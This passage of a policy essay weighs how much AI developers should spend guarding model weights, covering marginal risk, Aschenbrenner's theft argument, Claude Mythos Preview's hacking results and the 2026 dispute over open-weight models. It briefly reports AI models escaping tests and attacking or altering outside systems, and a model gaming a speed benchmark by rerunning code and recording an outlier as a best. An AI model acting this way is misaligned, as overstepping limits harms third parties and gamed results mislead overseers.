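The worked example treats every month of advantage as equally harmful, but a stolen model usually loses its edge gradually as better open models come out. If open models improve steadily, someone who steals the closed model at month 1 starts five months ahead of what he could download, is three months ahead by month 3, and is level at month 6. Adding up his advantage over time gives (*L* − *s*)²/2 instead of *L* − *s*, which is 12.5 when *L* is 6 and 2 when *L* is 3. Shortening the lag from six months to three therefore reduces the benefit of security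 by 84%, which makes the case for spending on it weaker still.

A thief's advantage does not decline gradually for every capability. Pilz and colleagues point out that a small increase in computing power can sometimes produce a large jump in what a model can do. If the stolen model can find a kind of software flaw that no free model can find, the thief keeps his full advantage until a free model matches it. The original formula fits that case better. Such thresholds matter most for the strongest unreleased models.

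In some contests a small lead is worth nearly as much as a large one. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a trader who is marginally faster than everyone else can take the profit from tiny price differences. Military and intelligence contests may work the same way. The marginal argument still holds in these cases, but the developer cannot estimate the harm of a theft from the length of the lead, because a second month of advantage may add little to the first. For other tasks, a lead is worth almost nothing. Programs could already identify more than 99% of handwritten digits correctly in the early 2000s, so a slightly better one would be of little use to a thief.

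The harm a thief can do also varies from month to month. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before others get the same capabilities without safeguards. A theft at month 1 catches defenders before they have done much of this work, so the first month of a thief's advantage is probably worse than the fifth. But a thief who needs three months to adapt a model and plan an attack cannot use a two-month lead. The formula averages over these differences, and a developer that knows which threats it fears can improve on it by estimating the harm for each month separately.

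### More than one kind of capability

The formula also requires a month *L* in which an open model matches the closed one, but models are seldom equal at everything. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares open and closed models on several stages of defensive cybersecurity work, ending with writing rules for detecting attacks. On each measure, the best open and best closed models differed by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, too little to rank them. On one stage, the median open model led the median closed model by 0.63 to 0.43 under the benchmark's own scoring but trailed it by 0.63 to 0.70 under a new scoring method. Because different models did best at different stages, the study does not combine its scores into one and suggests using the best model for each stage.

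A thief could follow the same advice, using a stolen model for the steps it does well and a free one for the rest, so an equally good free model might not make the stolen one redundant. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem about AI companies that relax their safeguards because a competitor's model is just as dangerous. Relaxing them leaves total risk unchanged only if bad actors know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Someone able to rob a frontier developer presumably knows about the free models and how to run them, so the first two conditions probably hold for theft, but the third is doubtful. A developer should therefore set *L* separately for each dangerous capability, and be cautious about assuming that the advantage ends once an open model matches its own model's overall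 score.

Finding *L* for a dangerous capability requires tests that are often missing. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open-weight models. Of the 37 model families they reviewed, released from 2025 to April 2026, only one had received all four and most had received none. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that an open model adds little risk if it merely copies something cheap and available elsewhere, but notes that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with such alternatives.

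The closed model is also hard to judge, especially when it is new. Its developer may discover some of its abilities only after many people have used it, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot account for risks nobody has thought of. A developer that wants to save money on security has an incentive to assume that open models are as good as its own. It should have to show that they are, at least for the most dangerous capabilities.

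### Whether open releases will continue

When a closed model is new, nobody knows when an open model will match it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that leading open models were less than a year behind on prominent benchmarks, but each further release depends on a company deciding to give away a model that was expensive to develop. Meta has already decided not to do so once, with Muse Wonder. A government could also forbid a release.

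Suppose there is an 80% chance that a comparable open model arrives at month 6 as usual, and a 20% chance that open releases stop and no comparable model appears until month 24, when falling training costs have let more companies build one. A theft at month 1 then gives the thief an expected advantage of 8.6 months instead of five. More than half of those 8.6 months come from the 20% chance that open releases stop. Cutting the chance of theft from 60% to 20% reduces the expected advantage by about 3.4 months instead of two.

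A developer therefore shouldn't rely only on the most recent lag when it uses the formula. If an open competitor drops out, the developer can tighten access to a file within weeks, but it can't build an isolated data centre in a month. Decisions about the slowest and most expensive defences have to be based on a forecast of the lag several years ahead, which is bound to be poor. This is a reason to buy some protection that looks excessive today, provided it would also protect later models.

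### Whether each release excuses the next

Many critics of marginal risk object that its baseline keeps rising. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, with a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. Every new model can look safe against the post-AI baseline even as the total danger becomes unacceptable. Companies often don't specify which baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they compare their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models.

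*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the practice a slippery slope, particularly for open releases, because a company can withdraw a closed model but not an open one. Williams and colleagues add that the least responsible developer can set the standard for the industry. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Little prevents this in AI because, as Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

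*marginal risk is bs*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, puts the objection most bluntly. A company can pass any test of marginal risk by taking smaller steps, and ten companies that each add 1% to the risk in a month add 10% between them. One commenter showed how little a marginal figure can reveal with a hypothetical calculation. If each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than three percentage points to a risk that nobody should accept.

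These criticisms are right about publishing dangerous models. A company that publishes one raises the baseline permanently for everyone, so it can't justify the release by pointing to the baseline. NTIA, which used the marginal approach, warned in 2024 that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one.

These objections have less force against the marginal argument about theft. If an open model can already help someone build a weapon, moving an equally capable closed model into an isolated data centre makes almost nobody safer, however high the total risk. A high total risk is a reason to work on defences against the weapon or to stop the next dangerous release, and money spent on the data centre can't fund either. A developer deciding what to spend on security should compare the stolen model with what a thief could already use, while a government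 deciding whether AI has become too dangerous should compare the present with a fixed point in the past. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recognises that the two baselines conflict when companies set their own limits: a fixed one may hold back a careful company while others go ahead, and a moving one may allow "risk creep".

Weak security can raise the baseline if stolen models help other developers catch up. Suppose a thief passes the closed model to a company that uses it to publish an equally capable open model at month 3 instead of month 6. Everyone who relies on open models then gets the capability three months early, but the formula counts only the thief's own advantage. The closed developer may also conclude from the shorter lag that its next model needs less protection, which would make the next theft easier. A developer should find out how competitors are catching up faster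 before it cuts security in response.

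## The view that the strongest unreleased models are a different kind of asset

The marginal argument works best for closed models that are already on sale, because outsiders can compare them with open ones. But a developer's strongest model may be available only to its own staff. According to the third view, a thief could use such a model to do things that nobody outside the company can do yet, perhaps including the research needed to build its successor. If so, the steady release of good open models can't reliably show how much harm the theft would do.

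### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He concedes to the sceptics that China would not gain much by stealing GPT-4 without knowing how OpenAI had trained it, so securing weights "doesn't matter that much right now". He also quotes Andreessen's Swiss cheese remark, but concludes from it that the labs should fix the holes in their security.

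Aschenbrenner thought that weights would become far more valuable once a model could do the work of AI researchers. Its developer could run many copies day and night to find better training methods and help train a better model, which would do research even faster. He calls this process an intelligence explosion, and he most feared a theft just before it began. A stolen GPT-4 would go out of date, but a stolen model that could do AI research could be used to develop better ones. Even a country that had been far behind could start its own intelligence explosion this way and eliminate the American lead. Both sides would then be racing too closely to take much care over safety.

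Aschenbrenner also argued that work on security had to begin years before the weights were worth stealing. Keeping out a determined state would take new hardware and differently designed data centres, and engineers would need several rounds of trial and error to get them right. He thought an automated researcher might be only three or four years away, so a crash programme had to start at once. A developer that started late would have to choose between pressing ahead, which in his view meant handing the model to China, and losing its lead while it waited for the security work. (Better models might shorten that work, since a model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them in its developer's own network.)

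He wanted the servers that run models protected as well as those that train them, because a company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would run automated researchers on both. He doubted that companies could provide this protection alone. He cited an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its first priority, and that only something like a government project could bring the chance below 10%.

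He answers the complaint that such measures would slow research by arguing that developers who lose a tenth of their speed keep the other nine-tenths as an advantage, while developers whose work leaks instantly keep none. This is too simple, because it assumes that everything leaks without strong security and nothing leaks with it. He argues more convincingly that a company that accepts the slowdown alone may lose business to competitors that don't, even if the country would be better off if all of them accepted it.

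A leading developer has now faced a mild form of the choice he described. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. One purpose was to improve the security of its weights (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. He may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Six weeks is a modest delay, but it is far too short to build anything like SL5.

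### What the argument assumes

Aschenbrenner's fear depends on four assumptions:

- Some capabilities have thresholds, so that a model just above one can do what models just below it practically never can.
- A model can greatly speed up the building of its successor.
- The thief has enough computing power to run many copies.
- The theft happens before an equally good open model appears.

Thresholds make each month of the thief's advantage more harmful, but a larger *h* in the earlier formula can account for that, so thresholds alone don't refute the marginal argument. Faster research is a bigger problem for the formula because it lets the thief keep part of his gain after open models have caught up.

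Suppose again that he steals a model at month *s* and that an open equal appears at month *L*. If the stolen model lets him do research *m* times as fast as his next-best model would, then by month *L* he has gained

(*m* − 1) × (*L* − *s*) months of extra progress.

If a model is stolen at month 1 and an open equal is released at month 6, the thief gains a month and a half when *m* is 1.3, ten months when it is 3, and 45 months when it is 10. The last figure is surely too high, since easy discoveries run out, but at that speed he could build models that nobody will release openly for years. Whether a model is a different kind of asset therefore depends largely on the size of *m*.

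### Mythos Preview and the hacking threshold

The best evidence for thresholds comes from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not put on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the main reason was the model's skill at breaking into software. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. The company offered access to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work only, so they could start fixing flaws before attackers had anything similar.

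*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Each model tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into exploits, or working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way of taking over a program remotely overnight, and they had a working exploit the next morning.

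In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues reported in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview had exploited 21 of 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome, to run arbitrary code. No other model did this with the same tools, although one succeeded on two flaws with the help of proprietary software.

Other tests of Mythos Preview show only a solid improvement. Anthropic reports that the score on CyberGym, where a model reproduces known flaws from a description, rose from 0.67 to 0.83. Cheng and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could take $35 million in a simulation of robbing smart contracts (programs that hold cryptocurrency), about 75% more than the next-best model.

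These results are compatible because an exploit is a chain of steps. In a hypothetical ten-step attack, raising a model's chance of completing each step from 60% to 95% raises its chance of completing the whole attack from 0.6% to 60%. Testers would see a good improvement on single steps but a new ability on whole attacks. A thief cares about whole attacks, so the stronger model is a different kind of asset to him even if the underlying progress was gradual.

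The new ability had limits. The Firefox test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines malicious code, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks without help. But it failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial system and found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with modern patches.

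Anthropic was also not the only developer above the threshold for long. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model for a small group of companies. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, rather than from training specifically to hack. Other developers, including those who publish their weights, should expect the same result if they make the same improvements.

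Fears about an unreleased model can also prove wrong. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the cases differ because OpenAI was taking a general precaution with a model it didn't understand, while Anthropic knew its model could find exploitable flaws in every major operating system. The test results support him, at least for attackers who would otherwise have lacked the skill.

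According to the article *Behold Mythos!* (2026), Anthropic later offered a successor, Claude Mythos 5, to selected partners and a public version with extra precautions, Claude Fable 5, to paying customers. Someone who stole the weights could remove those precautions and have a more dangerous model than the one Anthropic sells to the public, so a theft can still add to the danger after the public launch.

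### Discoveries in cryptography

Anthropic has also made discoveries with models it was holding back. In July it announced that Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Human experts had been reviewing HAWK for more than two years. The attack affected no system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

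On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm it had found with unreleased Claude models. In theory, the algorithm is the fastest known attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two American standards meant to protect data from future quantum computers. Otto (2026) explains in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that, against the versions in use, it is far slower than previously known attacks, and even those are much too slow to matter. A review group of cryptographers estimated that the algorithm would need at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations.

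The discoveries show that a developer's internal models can find things that specialists have missed. They are weaker evidence of a gap between those models and openly released ones, which might have made the same discoveries. To find out, researchers would have to give the open models the same problems and a similar budget.

A thief would probably care less about these results than about being able to produce more like them in private. Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks before it published, but an intelligence agency that used a stolen model to break a cipher would have good reason to keep the break secret.

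### Whether models speed up their successors

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most recent figures on AI doing AI research. In October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded 79% of the time when checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time when writing complex code for running finished models.

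Doubling in seven months is fast, but building a new model takes much more than a few hours' work. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time at each of ten successive tasks would complete all ten about once in 2,400 attempts if nobody corrected it. OpenAI's researchers correct their agents, so the agents are useful long before they can work alone. A thief with fewer good researchers would get less out of the same model. The arithmetic also gives Aschenbrenner some support, because steady progress on short tasks could rather suddenly make agents able to complete long ones.

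Anthropic's technical staff thought that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. The company estimated that the model less than doubled the pace of its research as a whole, partly because testing promising ideas takes computing power as well as people. It thought the gain in productivity would have to be about ten times larger to double that pace.

These figures allow a rough estimate of *m*. If the rate of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, and a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles it, then a fourfold gain raises it by about 30%. A rival developer that stole Mythos Preview and had it to itself for five months would gain about a month and a half of progress. This is probably an overestimate, because Anthropic compared the model with no AI at all, whereas the rival already has other models.

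Anthropic's threshold for serious concern is a model that can compress two years of AI progress into one. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not do this, but it was less confident than it had been for any earlier model. Only one of 18 employees surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. When asked to make a program faster, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a faster measurement by chance, and recorded an outlier as a new best.

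Those findings date from April, and newer models presumably help more. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development. The published evidence therefore shows that models are speeding up research by a growing amount, but not that any model could replace the researchers.

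### How much computing power a thief needs

A thief's computing power limits how many copies of a stolen model he can run. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a fictional scenario in which an American company, OpenBrain, keeps a model called Agent-2 for internal use and triples the pace of its research into training methods. Chinese agents use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and take roughly 4% of the model's three-terabyte file from each. The transfer takes less than two hours.

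Six months later, the Chinese developer is still working at only half of OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has 10% of the world's computing power and OpenBrain has 20%. The theft helps China considerably, but OpenBrain stays about two months ahead. The authors chose these figures themselves, so the story is not evidence that a real theft would turn out this way, but the figures are useful for a calculation.

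In the scenario, OpenBrain later uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of a newer model, Agent-3, and 25% to run experiments. The table shows what other actors could do if they stole Agent-3 and divided their computing power the same way. The shares in the last two rows are invented.

| Who has the file | Share of the world's AI computing power | Copies running | Experiments, compared with OpenBrain's |
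|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 250,000 | 100% |
| Leading Chinese developer | 10% | 125,000 | 50% |
| Large company | 1% | 12,500 | 5% |
| Criminal group | 0.001% | About 12 | 0.005% |

The criminal group could run about 200 copies if it gave up experiments, but then its automated researchers could not test their ideas. The large company would work at 5% of OpenBrain's pace if research speed rises in proportion to computing power, or at 22% if it rises only with the square root of computing power. Either way it would fall further behind, because OpenBrain still has the model too.

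Aschenbrenner doubts that a shortage of computing power would hold China back for long. He thinks China may be able to build more computing power than the United States, since the largest data centres would be easier to construct there, and that it might take fewer precautions. If so, a theft that only brought China's models level with American ones could be enough for it to win the race.

Hacking takes much less computing power. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 and uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, as well as several dozen other findings. The attack on HAWK took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*.

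Automated research costs more. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. Supplying 1,000 researchers at the median rate would cost $2.4 million a day, not counting experiments. A thief would not have to pay the developer's profit margin, but would still need a large data centre.

A gang could therefore do serious damage with a stolen hacking model, but only a state or a very large company could use a stolen automated researcher in the way Aschenbrenner feared. States and companies of that size tend to have good models already, so *m* is smaller for them than for anyone else.

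### Open models catch up and stolen models age

Open models have matched earlier advances in closed models within months. DeepSeek's R1 matched the long step-by-step reasoning of OpenAI's o1, and AISI found in 2026 that recent open models could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI warns that this finding does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview. Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within six to twelve months.

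Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February. The forecast by Cheng and colleagues puts wide availability nine to fifteen months after that date. A thief who copied the model on the first day could have had its abilities for most of that time, competing only with Anthropic, its partners and the few developers with something similar. That head start is a good reason to guard an unreleased model, even if the model does little to speed up research.

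A stolen copy also stops improving, while the developer goes on to build the next model. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, so the stolen copy is slightly out of date by the next morning. The developer also still has the training code, the data and the people who understand how the model was made. For Mythos Preview, these probably mattered more than the weights. Anthropic found that the model's gains were above its previous trend and, after interviewing the staff involved, attributed them to human research done without significant help from AI. A thief who took only the weights would not have the methods behind that research.

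This objection becomes weaker as models get better at research. Unlike a stolen hacking model, a stolen automated researcher can do some of the work of the team that would improve it, and copies of it might even work out some of the methods the thief didn't get. In an outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights behind an unpublished piece of machine-learning research, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find and implement those four. They also thought the task was unusually easy to automate because the model could check its ideas quickly, and Mythos Preview still missed the remaining insight.

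A developer deciding whether to start on SL5 has to guess what its models will be able to do when the work is finished. Suppose there is a 90% chance that its best model will then have an *m* of 1.3 and a 10% chance that *m* will be 10. With the same five months between theft and open release, a theft would give a well-equipped rival an average of almost six months of extra progress, with more than three-quarters of that coming from the case where *m* is 10. A developer that gave that case a 1% chance would get an average of less than two months, and could reasonably decide to spend the money elsewhere.

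## The view that dangerous open releases need limits too

A closed developer deciding how well to guard its weights can't control what other companies release openly. Governments can restrict those releases, and the companies that publish can choose to withhold them. Some people therefore want limits on dangerous open releases, arguing that a capability too dangerous for a thief to have is also too dangerous to publish.

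### The consistency argument

Publishing a model usually leads to more misuse than theft does, since a thief tends to keep the copy private. The consistency and marginal arguments share the premise that guarding a model achieves little while an equally capable one is free. People who make the marginal argument take the free model as given and conclude that the developer can spend less on security, while those who make the consistency argument start from the model's danger and conclude that nobody should have published the free one.

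How well the argument works depends on why people fear the theft. It works for capabilities that are dangerous when many people have them, such as help with making a pathogen. It works less well if the fear is that one state will gain an advantage over others, because publication gives the others the model too. It doesn't apply to a company that guards its weights only to protect its sales.

People who accept the argument disagree about which limits to set. A government could forbid developers to publish some open models, or forbid companies to use them. It could instead require every sufficiently capable model to pass safety tests before release. Özcan and colleagues propose a graded version, in which a risk assessment determines how open each release may be. Governments could also leave the decision to developers, some of whom already choose not to release everything. The American dispute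 of July 2026 began with a ban on use, the bluntest of these options.

### Kimi K3 and the threat of a ban

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, the forerunner of K3.1 Pro, on 16 July. Within a day it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a popular leaderboard for front-end coding, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Moonshot at first offered K3 only through its own service and promised to release the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers examined the model's hacking skills before the open release, as the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records.

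On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that K3 had revived efforts inside the administration to impose de facto bans on foreign open models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow motion ban on Chinese AI models* said officials had considered putting Chinese labs on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American companies that host Chinese models meet security requirements and accept liability. The Commerce Department had reportedly drafted rules a year earlier, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them.

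The threats soon became public. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes coordinated statements in which the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions were an option.

None of this followed from the consistency argument. The officials worried about cybersecurity, but their options targeted models by country of origin. Such a ban could cover a harmless Chinese model and miss a dangerous American one.

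The industry replied on 24 July with a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, and Google and OpenAI signed that weekend. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August, and a later copy, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists about 270. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply on 27 July, the day Moonshot uploaded K3's weights.

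### The letter's case for open weights

The signatories' main argument is economic. With open weights, startups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier-model prices for routine work. Many companies can adapt and sell the same model, so developers, cloud providers and chip makers face more competition. Customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on a single supplier.

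The signatories also argue that openness may make AI safer. Intruders can breach closed models, and outsiders may not notice when one fails. If a few providers hold all the advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and oppose premature restrictions.

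Two events that summer support them. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. They stayed offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Nobody could have switched off copies of a model that users had already downloaded.

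The other event was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test. Uren reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with closed frontier models, but their safeguards hindered the work because it involved sending them real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. An attacker also benefits from a model that doesn't refuse to handle attack commands.

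The point about breaches does not help the case for publishing a dangerous model. If it would be harmful for intruders to get the weights, publishing them guarantees what a breach only threatens. If it would be harmless, that kind of breach hardly matters. Someone who worries about stolen weights should want better security for them. (Intruders might also tamper with a closed model or knock it offline, and then an open alternative would be useful.)

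Waiting for demonstrated harm also suits closed models better than open ones, for which the demonstration would have to come from tests before release.

Both sides have money at stake. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, points out that wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which cheap open ones undercut. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety to defend its business. But Google and OpenAI also sell closed models, and they signed the letter.

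### Amodei's two threats

In the reply, which Anthropic published on its website, Amodei writes that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He accepts much of the economic case and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government, most plausibly China's, will build stronger models than the United States has and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He thinks this threat doesn't depend on whether the models are open, because China could train the most dangerous one in secret and give it only to its army and security services.

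His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will not behave as their developers intended. He thinks open weights may be worse than closed ones in this respect, whatever country they come from, because it is so hard to maintain safeguards, monitor use or recall a model once its weights are released. Banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

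The consistency argument applies only to the second fear. If a state secretly stole Anthropic's best weights, that would add to the first fear, and limits on publishing weights would not prevent the theft. Amodei can therefore want closed weights guarded against China without wanting open models banned, as long as the closed models are ahead of the open ones.

He asks for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He disputes the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He wants tests to settle such questions.

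### Testing open and closed models alike

Mandatory testing achieves little if a developer can publish a model that fails, so an effective testing requirement has to include a ban on models that fail. Amodei's reply does not specify what should happen to such models. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes banning open models as a category but would ban any model, open or closed, that fails its safety assessment.

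MacCarthy's best example is Meta. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta was then planning to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it absurd that planning to publish the weights should exempt the newer model from the tests its predecessor needed.

A common objection is that testing open models is pointless, because anyone can strip out the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around the safeguards of closed models, through distillation and fine-tuning. This reply is rather weak, because the developer of a closed model can at least watch for such attempts and block them. A better reply is that testers can remove the safeguards first, as in the worst-case testing that the Singapore Consensus calls for.

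MacCarthy mentions a researcher who asked an open Chinese model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that removing the safeguards worked. A proper test would also have to establish whether the answer was correct and went beyond what a search engine provides.

The same standard would be harder for open models to meet. Suppose a regulator requires that a model give ordinary users no serious help in making a pathogen. A closed developer could pass by training its model to refuse such requests, even if it could otherwise answer them. An open developer would have to show that its model couldn't help even after someone had removed the refusals, which probably means keeping the relevant information out of the model. A neutral rule would therefore stop more open releases than closed ones. That is hardly unfair if the danger is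 real, but Amodei's even-handed wording makes the unequal effect easy to miss.

In August the White House did almost the opposite by leaving open models out of its voluntary framework, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported. One lobbyist told Axios that a scheme that relies on developers' cooperation was never going to be the right tool for K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. But the exemption also covers American open models, whose developers the government could easily ask to cooperate. The administration thus chose to review only models that their developers can still withdraw after release, which is impossible for open models.

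### Restraint by open developers

Before releasing K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth.

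This kind of restraint should last longer than training a model to refuse, because a user has to teach the model the missing material instead of switching off a refusal. But the effect was small, probably because hacking skill comes from general improvements in coding and reasoning, as Carlini and colleagues said of Mythos Preview. A developer that wanted to remove most of the skill might have to make the model worse at programming, which few would do voluntarily.

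Other developers keep their strongest models closed. In November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). Safety may not have been the reason. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) notes that Alibaba had already kept Qwen 3 Max closed. It cites Chinese reports of a January disagreement between Alibaba engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who cared more about revenue from paid access.

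Commercial pressure can also favour openness. A director at Z.ai told an interviewer that a Chinese company has to publish its weights to enter the American market, because customers there won't trust its online service. Such a company would lose foreign customers by withholding its weights, and a competitor could win those customers by publishing. Voluntary restraint is therefore most likely from companies that can earn more by selling access, and it may end when their business changes.

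### Whether limits in one country bind

A dangerous capability becomes freely available when the first developer anywhere publishes it. To see how this affects national limits, suppose a closed developer finishes a model at month 0, and a Chinese company would publish an equally capable one at month 6, an American company at month 10 and a European company at month 15. The last column of the table uses the earlier example, in which a theft would happen at month 1 and better security cuts its chance from 60% to 20%. These numbers are also invented.

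| Countries that forbid publication | First equal open model | Months of a thief's advantage that better security saves |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 6 | 2.0 |
| United States only | Month 6 | 2.0 |
| China only | Month 10 | 3.6 |
| Both | Month 15 | 5.6 |

An American limit alone achieves nothing in this example, because the American company was not going to publish first. A Chinese limit gains four months. Because Chinese developers supply the strongest open models, the Chinese government's decisions currently matter more than the American government's. The last column also shows that limits on publishing make weight security more valuable.

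The example may make the limits look more effective than they would be, because a company elsewhere might publish sooner if it saw an abandoned market to take over. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that American rules penalising open models would give other countries the lead in them. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* similarly questions whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability or only leads some people to get it elsewhere.

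MacCarthy thinks a national ban could still do some good after publication. Most people get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He compares such a ban to a ban on guns, which some criminals will still obtain. The comparison is fairly good for very large models. Few people own machines that can run a model the size of K3, so shutting off the American clouds would inconvenience many would-be attackers. It would do much less to stop people who use smaller models, foreign clouds or their own servers. American officials had not taken even this step by the autumn. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had sanctioned no Chinese developer over distillation.

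China may limit releases for its own reasons. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models, with options up to barring public release. Cheung and Wang report that officials at the meetings also suggested treating the theft or leaking of AI technology as a national security offence. Discussing limits on publication together with guards against theft is the consistency argument in practice.

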